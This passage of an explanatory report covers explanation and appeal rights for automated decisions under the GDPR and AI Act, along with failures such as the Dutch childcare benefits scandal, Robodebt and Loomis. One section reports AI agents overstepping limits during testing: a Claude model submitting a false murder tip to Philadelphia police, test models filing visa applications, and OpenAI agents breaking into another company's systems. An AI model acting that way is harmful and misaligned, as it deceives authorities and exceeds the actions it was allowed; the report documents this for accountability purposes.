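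The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on a different version of the problem later that year. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. When a woman asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA told her little and argued that the banks made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court hearing her case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects.

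The ruling depends heavily on the words "almost all". Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholarship, points out that the hard question was whether a score counts as a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave to answer it. The Court did not set a percentage. The advice in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment probably would not count as a decision, because the professionals so often ignored it, but it still changed whom they chose. A program can apparently be biased and influence decisions without falling under Article 22.

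The woman ranked 130th has a good argument if the recruiter never opens a file below number 40, because the ranking has then decided her case. If the recruiter opens the 20 or so files with career gaps, the argument is much weaker for those applicants, since a person has at least read their files, but it still holds for the other 140.

Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that governments had dropped this change from an early compromise text. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance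 but raise privacy concerns*.

### What an explanation must contain

A second CJEU case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as unlikely to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its reasoning, and the firm objected, citing trade secrets. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the firm had broken the law, because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told CK nothing new, and she went back to court.

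By then there were signs that the firm's account was untrue. The information it had given CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment that lost her the contract showed the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the firm give her the personal data it had used, the formula and the value it had assigned her on each factor. He also proposed that it list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

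The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set a standard for explanations that makes them easier to read but harder to check. CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to understand the decision and contest it. Neither the formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The firm could not use its system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

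The Court also struck down the Austrian rule that normally let trade secrets defeat a request. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This partly addresses the worry about honesty, because someone independent can compare the explanation with the system. But this check happens only if the person pursues the matter, and CK had been waiting more than five years since winning in Austria.

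The Court also indicated that CK could obtain the actual credit profile through the ordinary right of access, which doesn't depend on whether the decision was automated. This could help the woman at number 130 more than the main ruling, because she can probably ask the employer for her score, and perhaps her rank, even if a recruiter rejected her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act partly fills the gap left by the word "solely". Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a recruiter was also involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

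| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on the output of most Annex III systems, with or without a human |
| What the organisation must explain | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
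| Right to human intervention and to contest | Yes, where the organisation relies on a contract or consent | None in the article |

The article has considerable limits. It excludes critical infrastructure, and it covers AI in products such as medical devices only if the use also appears in Annex III. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In a comment written just before the Act's adoption, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked how much the new right would add if the GDPR already contained one, and concluded that it could still be useful. The main reason seems to be the cases where a human is involved in the decision process.

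An employer could perhaps satisfy Article 86 by writing that software ranked the applications by qualifications and experience and that a recruiter then reviewed the ranking. The woman would learn the software's role and the main elements of the decision, but not that her career gap had counted against her. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, warns that without guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants explanations to be detailed enough to reveal a breach of the Act, such as missing human oversight, so that the person can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

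It isn't clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's amending regulation did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the section that classifies hiring software as high-risk until December 2027. An employer could argue that Article 86 does not cover hiring software until then. The exemption for systems already on the market could also block the applicant's claim, because it covers "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers.

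### A loan applicant who follows the advice

Even an explanation that meets the CJEU's standard can mislead the person who relies on it. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a bank's program refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests raising it to $14,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, the form the Court suggested.

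She works out that she can save $5,000 a year if she raises her income to $55,000. Two years later she has her $14,000 and reapplies. But the bank's statement was about a 32-year-old earning $50,000, and it may not apply to her now that she is 34 and earns more.

Suppose the model requires $14,000 from people under 33 who earn less than $52,000, and $20,000 from everybody else. It would then refuse her again, although the bank's explanation was true when it was given. No loan officer would write such a rule, but some common models, such as random forests, combine hundreds of small rules learned from past data, which can make the boundary between approval and refusal jagged. She cannot tell from the explanation whether her bank's model works this way.

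Günther and colleagues identify three things that an applicant would naturally assume.

| Assumption | In plain words | How it could fail for her |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $14,000 is enough, more is enough too | She saves $16,000, and the model refuses her |
| Stability of the suggestion | The target still works if other facts about her change a little | She turns 34, and the target is now $20,000 |
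| Stability around her own case | Similar people would get similar advice | A colleague who earns $49,000 is told to change something else entirely |

The model gives an application x a score f(x), and the bank approves the loan if f(x) is at least some threshold t. The suggested application is stable if each fact about the applicant has a lower and an upper limit such that every combination within those limits scores at least t. Monotonicity in savings means that adding any amount to the balance never takes the score below t. Günther and colleagues prove that a suggestion with neither kind of stability is uninformative, meaning it does not reliably constrain how the model behaves elsewhere, and monotonicity alone does not make it informative.

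### What an explanation card adds

They propose that the provider, who can examine the model, work out these limits and print them beside the explanation. The sample card comes from a simple model trained on old German credit records. It tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. It says this advice remains valid as long as her savings stay above 100 marks and she does not open a checking account. It adds that her housing and other credits make no difference, but that a new job or another dependant might. The card also says that similar applicants under the age of 26.5 get the same refusal and advice.

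That is much more useful than the single sentence. An applicant probably would not have guessed that opening a checking account could hurt her chances. She also learns that age plays some part, which she might prefer to contest rather than work around. A counterfactual alone is more helpful for complying with a rule than for challenging it, because it takes the rule as given.

A card can also show that an explanation is nearly useless, for example if its advice to save holds only while the loan applicant's income stays within $200 of its present level. But the card describes only the current model. If the bank retrains the model next year, the limits on the card may no longer hold, and the applicant's savings may not get her the loan. A written promise to lend on the stated terms for two years would protect her better than any description of the model, though banks have good reasons not to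 make one.

Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on users and leave that to future work. They cite earlier research in which people found ranges easier to understand than single values in explanations, which is encouraging, but people may also skip parts of a longer document. A test would be cheap to run. Half the participants would get the bank's one-sentence explanation and half would get the card. Everyone would plan their finances for two years, and the researchers would run each plan through the model and count how many got the loan.

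### Asking for the data

Rights of this kind depend on organisations answering requests. In a Dutch study published in 2018 by René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten, members of the public together sent more than a hundred access requests to companies and public bodies and shared the replies. Many organisations did not comply with the law. The replies varied widely in quality, and participants did not find them an effective way to learn what was happening to their data.

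The replies became more useful when participants compared them, because people who had written to similar organisations could see which ones had left something out, which nobody can judge from a single reply. Similarly, if 30 rejected job applicants obtained their scores and compared them with their CVs, they might find a pattern around career gaps that no individual explanation would reveal. A union and a campaign group that collects workers' data gave the Uber drivers this kind of support, but in October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not fully complied with the order to explain itself, and imposed a penalty of €584,000.

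Governments now want to let organisations refuse more requests. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), organisations could treat a request as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", such as when someone sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm. Thirty applicants who each make one request shouldn't fit that description, though an employer might argue that they do.

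### Who appeals, and who wins

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, where insurers increasingly use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. The figures cover all refusals, because insurers don't report separately on decisions that software made or influenced. KFF, a health policy research group, publishes figures for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace and for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance program for older and disabled people. The health department's inspector general has also studied Medicare Advantage.

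| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% | Under 0.5% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2014–2016 | 1% | 75% | 0.75% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval before treatment, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |

The share of appeals that succeed is easy to confuse with the share of all decisions that are wrong. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges that a program it used to predict how long patients need nursing care has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals reverse fewer than two in a thousand refusals, and the 90% covers only patients who thought their case worth appealing. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

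A random sample gives a better idea of how many refusals are wrong. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined 250 refusals of prior approval by large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 130 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. At the 2023 rates, 117 of the 1,000 people refused appeal and 96 win. Even if all 96 had been wrongly refused, another 34 wrong refusals would stand. The true number is probably higher, since some appeals succeed because the doctor sends in a missing document, not because the insurer broke the rules. The sample dates from 2019, so it is only roughly comparable with the 2023 appeal rates.

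A high success rate on appeal is therefore good for people who appeal, but it is little evidence of how everyone else was treated. It may even result from a policy of refusing freely and reversing the decision for the few who object. Doctors' offices file many of the Medicare appeals, which helps explain why denials are appealed so much more often there than in marketplace plans, whereas rejected job applicants have no such office to appeal for them.

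### Fifty years of credit notices

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Within 30 days they must either give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The official commentary on the rule advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and allows the lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. By that standard, the bank in the loan example could write only "account balance". The applicant could probably guess from this short reason whether her balance should be higher or lower, but she would not learn by how much.

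If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the notice must also say which agency supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 consumers went through their credit reports with a trained helper, which most people who get a notice don't have. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and about 5% had errors serious enough that they could have been paying more for loans.

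The rule is old, but there is surprisingly little evidence on what refused applicants do after they read the notice. The closest thing to a good trial involved people who had not been refused anything. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman worked with a lender that told some of more than 400,000 student borrowers that they could look up their credit score. A year later, those borrowers had fewer late payments and slightly higher scores than the rest. Regular reminders about something people can control seem to help a little, which fits Fung and colleagues' conditions, but this result may not apply to a one-off letter after a refusal.

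### Feeling fairly treated

Experiments provide much more evidence about how such rights make people feel. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge a loan decision made by an algorithm, varying whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations improved people's ratings of how well the applicant had been informed, and the option to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either rating, although it is the safeguard the AI Act relies on most.

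People seem to want a human involved when something has gone wrong. In a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, participants preferred quick appeals in which a person reviewed the decision and they could take part themselves. They called this the fairest process partly because they thought it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. People apparently value a reviewer who will hear their side quite differently from an unseen overseer, though both count as "human involvement".

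Explanations can also make a decision seem less fair. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not make the division seem fairer, and showing people how it determined their own share made some of them think the division less fair. Letting the group change the division consistently improved fairness ratings.

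Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was biased against certain groups. If an employer surveyed all 200 applicants, the 40 it put forward would probably be quite satisfied with its software because it had favoured them.

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students do a task towards a set goal. Some could comment before the experimenter fixed the goal, some could comment only afterwards, when they could not change it, and some could not comment at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than did those who could not comment. An employer could therefore get some of the perceived fairness of an appeal by inviting comments that nobody reads.

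Being heard has value in itself, and an honest explanation can save correctly rejected applicants from making a hopeless appeal. But people who feel fairly treated are presumably less likely to appeal, so a reassuring letter could leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 1,000 people. The first sends a warm letter with a comment box and an appeal form. Of those rejected, 1% appeal and 80% of those win, so the employer corrects eight mistakes. The second sends a curt letter but has a second recruiter read every rejected file with a long career gap, and corrects 300 mistakes. Applicants would very likely still prefer the first employer in a survey.

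Timing also separates the two. By the time the woman at number 130 receives an explanation, someone else may have the job. A successful complaint might then bring her an apology, compensation or a place in the next round. To estimate how many people its appeals process fails, an employer would have to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged rejections, as the inspector general did.

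## Who answered for failures on record

An appeal can correct one decision, but when a fault has affected thousands of people, somebody also has to explain the system. Accountability in Bovens's sense depends on whether a court, regulator or parliament can make them explain it. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the evidence comes from two benefits scandals, a criminal sentence in Wisconsin, and an AI company's tests that reached live websites.

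### The moral crumple zone

Ben Green's complaint that oversight can push blame down the hierarchy resembles a better-known argument by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame for behaviour they had little power to change, while the technology and its maker largely escape it.

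One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, but the operators trusted the light and cut back the cooling water.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

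Elish's crumple zone is a claim about how much of the blame a person takes, so it can apply to someone who was at fault, as Vasquez was. If Elish is right, blame should tend to fall on whoever was closest to the output, and little of it should reach people higher up.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority gave each claimant of childcare benefit a risk score between 0 and 1, according to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. A high score sent the file to a civil servant for manual review, so the system formally had human oversight. But Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that the reviewer got no information about why the score was high. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because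 the officials did not know either.

The authority often demanded the full allowance back over a small error or a missing document. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks* describes a student with three children under six who received a bill for more than €100,000. Tens of thousands of families fell into debt, and the state took more than a thousand children into care. The model was only one cause. Investigators also pursued all the customers of a suspect childcare agency at once, and the courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years. A clearer explanation of the model's scores would therefore have spared only some of these families.

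The caseworkers exposed none of this. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose clients had used the same agency, kept asking questions, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two persistent members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. In 2019 some parents finally received their files, with many pages blacked out.

The most damaging document was an internal memo from March 2017, in which Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits office, argued that the office had wronged one group of families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo surfaced only in 2020. That December a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and in January 2021 the whole government resigned. Mark Rutte was prime minister again within a year, and prosecutors declined to open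 a criminal case against the tax authority.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), partly for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationality on file until June 2020 without a legal basis. The stored data was itself evidence of the violation. A further fine of €3.7 million followed over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that held records on more than 244,000 people. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, remarked that the government was in effect fining itself.

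Checks of the tax authority's remaining automated selection tools have been slow since the scandal. The regulator's urgent request for a plan to test them against the GDPR's limits on automated decisions came only in August 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The tax authority submitted a plan on 1 December, the last permitted day.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by simple division, without machine learning. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Tax records show that she earned A$13,000. The scheme would divide that by 26 and infer that she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 when she claimed benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an official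 would conclude that she had been overpaid by A$200 each fortnight. She would get a bill for A$2,600 that she did not owe.

She could avoid this by proving her actual earnings, but the scheme began in 2015 and reached back to the 2010–11 tax year. The scheme left the checking to the person with the least access to payroll records.

Officials had recorded the legal flaw in Robodebt before the scheme started. In November 2014 David Mason, a manager at the Department of Social Services, warned in an email that income averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. His department's lawyers reached much the same view. Yet the proposal a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*,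 notes that without the advice, ministers could keep maintaining that the scheme was legally sound.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that April that it was operating consistently with the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him. Her department's first response left out the 2014 legal advice, and its second wrongly suggested that officials had since revised the plan to address the lawyers' concerns. Louise Macleod, who had worked on the Ombudsman's investigation, learned during the later public inquiry that officials had withheld key documents from her, The Canberra Times reported. The Ombudsman's report did some harm, because officials restarted the scheme after it and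 ran it until September 2019, when the government's chief legal adviser on such questions reported that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

Some recipients had already won at the tribunal that hears benefit appeals. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled from 2017 onward that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so others with the same kind of bill had no easy way to learn of them.

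The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It conceded a test case in the Federal Court in 2019 and settled a class action the next year for A$1.2 billion. After a change of government, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and made the government hand over more than 958,000 documents. The commission also got past legal privilege and cabinet secrecy, which The New Daily's *'Rushed and disastrous'* (2023) calls two "iron curtains" that protect government.

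The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. In 2026 the Commission found that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal. It found that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because criminal courts could not admit key statements it had obtained using its coercive powers, and it judged that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

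The paperwork had more effect in civil litigation. The victims' lawyers used what the Royal Commission had uncovered to reopen the class action, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Loomis and the written cautions

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

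Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula the company kept secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required every later report containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores describe groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular high-risk person;
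- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as riskier than they are;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
- the developers had not designed it for sentencing.

These instructions for use are reasonable, and franker than most model cards, but a judge who reads them still can't tell whether the score in front of him is wrong. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) made this objection and added that the cautions don't show how serious the criticisms are.

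Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the cautions in a 2021 experiment, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and showed them 50 real cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The cautions changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Rewriting the cautions in plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the tool was. This is the closest to a direct test of a legally required warning about an algorithm, although the participants were people with jury experience deciding on bail, rather than judges passing sentence. No one appears to have compared Wisconsin sentences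 before and after the ruling.

An earlier Wisconsin case went differently. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2016 that a judge had sentenced Paul Zilly to two years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores. Tim Brennan, who had helped create the tool, then testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said that he would probably have given that sentence without the score. Brennan's testimony made roughly the same point as the last caution now given to every judge in the state, but a judge may be much less likely to overlook a live witness at a hearing about one sentence than a standard paragraph.

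No one had to give Loomis a comparable account. The court turned down the company's request to file a brief, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of the tool was a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. No one established whether Loomis's scores were right.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. Anthropic was having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic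 AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's later statement that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic itself found the incident in stored transcripts of its tests. It had begun reviewing them in July, after its rival OpenAI admitted that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic reached the Philadelphia transcript on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in a spam folder only after Anthropic contacted them.

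Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to notice the tip and nine to report it, so reading the logs sooner would have helped far more than reporting sooner. Police also pointed out that staff vet every tip before investigators see it, but a spam filter stopped this tip before anyone could vet it. Officials did not explain why it went to spam.

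Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved and met the police, who went public shortly before the company did. Its report of 9 October covered other unintended actions on government sites but did not name the agencies, and some affected parties had asked not to be named, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A State Department official said that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, none of which the department processed, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

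The company ended the testing process that led to the tip and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. Press reports mention no penalty. The Trump administration announced that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents, but it did not specify how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not notify them.

This case did the least damage of the four and came to light fastest. But Anthropic made the records, decided when to search them and wrote the account. To the police, the tip was just more anonymous spam, and they could not have asked for a transcript they didn't know existed.

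### Where the blame settled

Elish's theory fits these cases only moderately well. In the Netherlands, the caseworkers were in the position she describes, with formal responsibility and no information, but the public mostly blamed ministers and senior officials. In Robodebt, the two officials with findings against them did not work directly with the system, and they answered for what they had hidden, which they did control.

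In both benefits scandals, however, the authorities first blamed the recipients, treating them as cheats and leaving them to prove otherwise, for years in some cases. The recipients had less control over the system than any operator, and for a long time their supposed dishonesty protected the scheme from scrutiny. This looks like a crumple zone that Elish's account, based on accidents with an operator at the controls, doesn't quite cover.

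Wisconsin's judges are formally responsible for their sentences, but they risk very little by relying on a score, while the defendant serves the time if the score is misleading. The Philadelphia tip had no operator, and the Business Times described the model as "rogue". Blaming a model can protect the people who wrote its instructions, much as blaming a pilot protects an aircraft maker, although here Anthropic itself published the gap in the instructions.

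Accidents like the Arizona crash happen in seconds, and the person at the controls is the obvious suspect. The benefits scandals lasted years and were recorded in memos, so investigators had the time and evidence to investigate people higher up.

### Records as evidence

That trail is the best argument for documentation in these cases. Three of the records later led to somebody having to explain a failure. None of the records in the table would have helped a caseworker or a judge decide the case in front of them, at least in the form and place in which they existed.

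| Case | Record | Written | When outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Palmen's memo | 2017 | 2020 |
| Robodebt | Legal advice against averaging | 2014 | 2022, at the Royal Commission's hearings; the Ombudsman had received it in 2017 with a misleading explanation |
| Loomis | COMPAS's weighting of its factors | Before 2013 | Never |
| False tip | Transcript of the test | July 2026 | October 2026 |

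The people who could use the records had unusual powers or patience. A welfare recipient could not have obtained 958,000 documents. Journalists sometimes manage without legal powers. In a separate Dutch case, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that Rotterdam had used to score welfare recipients for risk, after public records requests and months of negotiation. Its reporters ran experiments on the model that showed how it cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. Outsiders with a working copy of a model can find bias that officials never documented, but Amnesty could not run such experiments on the Dutch tax authority's model.

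Records also have to last until a failure comes to light. The AI Act lets deployers delete a high-risk system's logs after six months unless another law requires them to be kept longer. The Philadelphia tip came to light within that time, but the Dutch and Australian families' cases took years. Providers must keep the technical file for ten years, which is more realistic, but that file describes the product and doesn't record what happened to individual applicants.

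The decisive documents in the benefits scandals were emails, memos and legal advice not written for publication. A duty to document might not have produced them, and could even lead officials to write less down. A formal file can also look complete because unfavourable advice was never finalised. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that income averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

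The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme responded partly by recommending more documentation. It recommended that budget proposals state whether the government's own solicitors had reviewed and agreed with advice on whether the law must change, and that departments record the basis for their assumptions. It also wanted the standard wording on legal risk to make clear who had given what advice. A required statement is harder to leave out than a memo, and an official who wanted to mislead ministers would have to do so in writing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has made the changes to its budget process and that they should be enough to prevent a repeat. It is too early to know whether they will be, and officials had also made misleading statements to the Ombudsman in writing.

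### The failures that leave no inquiry

Inquiries examine only failures that happened, so they miss the cases where documentation prevented one. Suppose 100 organisations each have a faulty system, and writing the test report leads 60 of them to fix it. The other 40 go ahead, and investigators eventually look into four. All four inquiries will find that the documents existed but did not prevent the failure. Someone who read only inquiries would conclude that documentation is useless, although in this example it prevented 60% of the harm.

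The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because famous scandals are likely to be ones with good records. Where nobody wrote anything down, victims may never be able to show that their cases were more than individual bad luck, and no inquiry follows. This makes records seem more decisive than they would be in a typical failure.

In aviation, safety researchers can also study some of the occasions when something worked. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and regulators offer those who report some protection from penalties. Anthropic's report is a little like a near-miss report, since a tip in a spam folder hurt nobody. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents probably would not apply to such a case, because it covers deaths, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights. It also would not apply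 to a hiring-software vendor that sees in its own test report how the program treats people with career gaps and retrains it before the first sale.

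## Public trust in surveys and survey experiments

The AI Act could prevent a lot of harm without making anyone trust AI more, because vendors get no public credit for faults they fix before a sale. The European Commission nevertheless promises that the Act will let Europeans trust AI. Most people tell pollsters that rules would reassure them. Researchers have also run experiments in which they told randomly chosen people how an AI system works, who used it or who had certified it. In several of these experiments, this information lowered people's trust.

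### What people say would reassure them

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and let them choose several answers. Laws and regulations came top with 72%, followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information on how an AI system had reached a decision about them (61%). British supporters of regulation often quote the 72% figure.

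The first round, *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023), surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, and 62% of them chose laws. A ten-point rise is too large to be chance in samples of this size. But the institutes call the comparison only indicative, because the second sample added Northern Ireland and included extra people from groups that surveys often miss.

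People who choose "laws and regulations" are predicting how they would feel about a law nobody has described to them, and their survey answers can't show whether they are right. The UK passed no comprehensive AI law between the two rounds, so the rise from 62% to 72% can't be a response to one.

Worry probably explains more of it. Over the same two years, concern rose about all six uses of AI covered in both rounds. For example, the share concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims rose from 44% to 59%. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, an opinion piece, argues that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter rules, as banks found after the 2008 financial crisis. If so, the 72% reflects unease about AI as much as faith in law.

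American polls also show support for regulation alongside anxiety and distrust. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more, and more people feel anxious than hopeful about AI. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that distrust of large technology companies also crosses party lines.

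The wording of a question can make public demand for AI safeguards look stronger. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. In a late-2025 Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 UK adults, described in *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), 89% agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them, even if that means waiting longer. Few people will argue against proven safety when delay is the only drawback mentioned, and the question sets a standard that no product fully meets, because none is ever proved entirely safe.

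In the same poll, 89% said it was important to regulate AI independently, but 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating. Many people evidently want rules but doubt the people who would write them. This complicates the claim that laws build trust, since a law is unlikely to reassure someone who expects the industry to shape it.

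### How to find out whether a law reassures people

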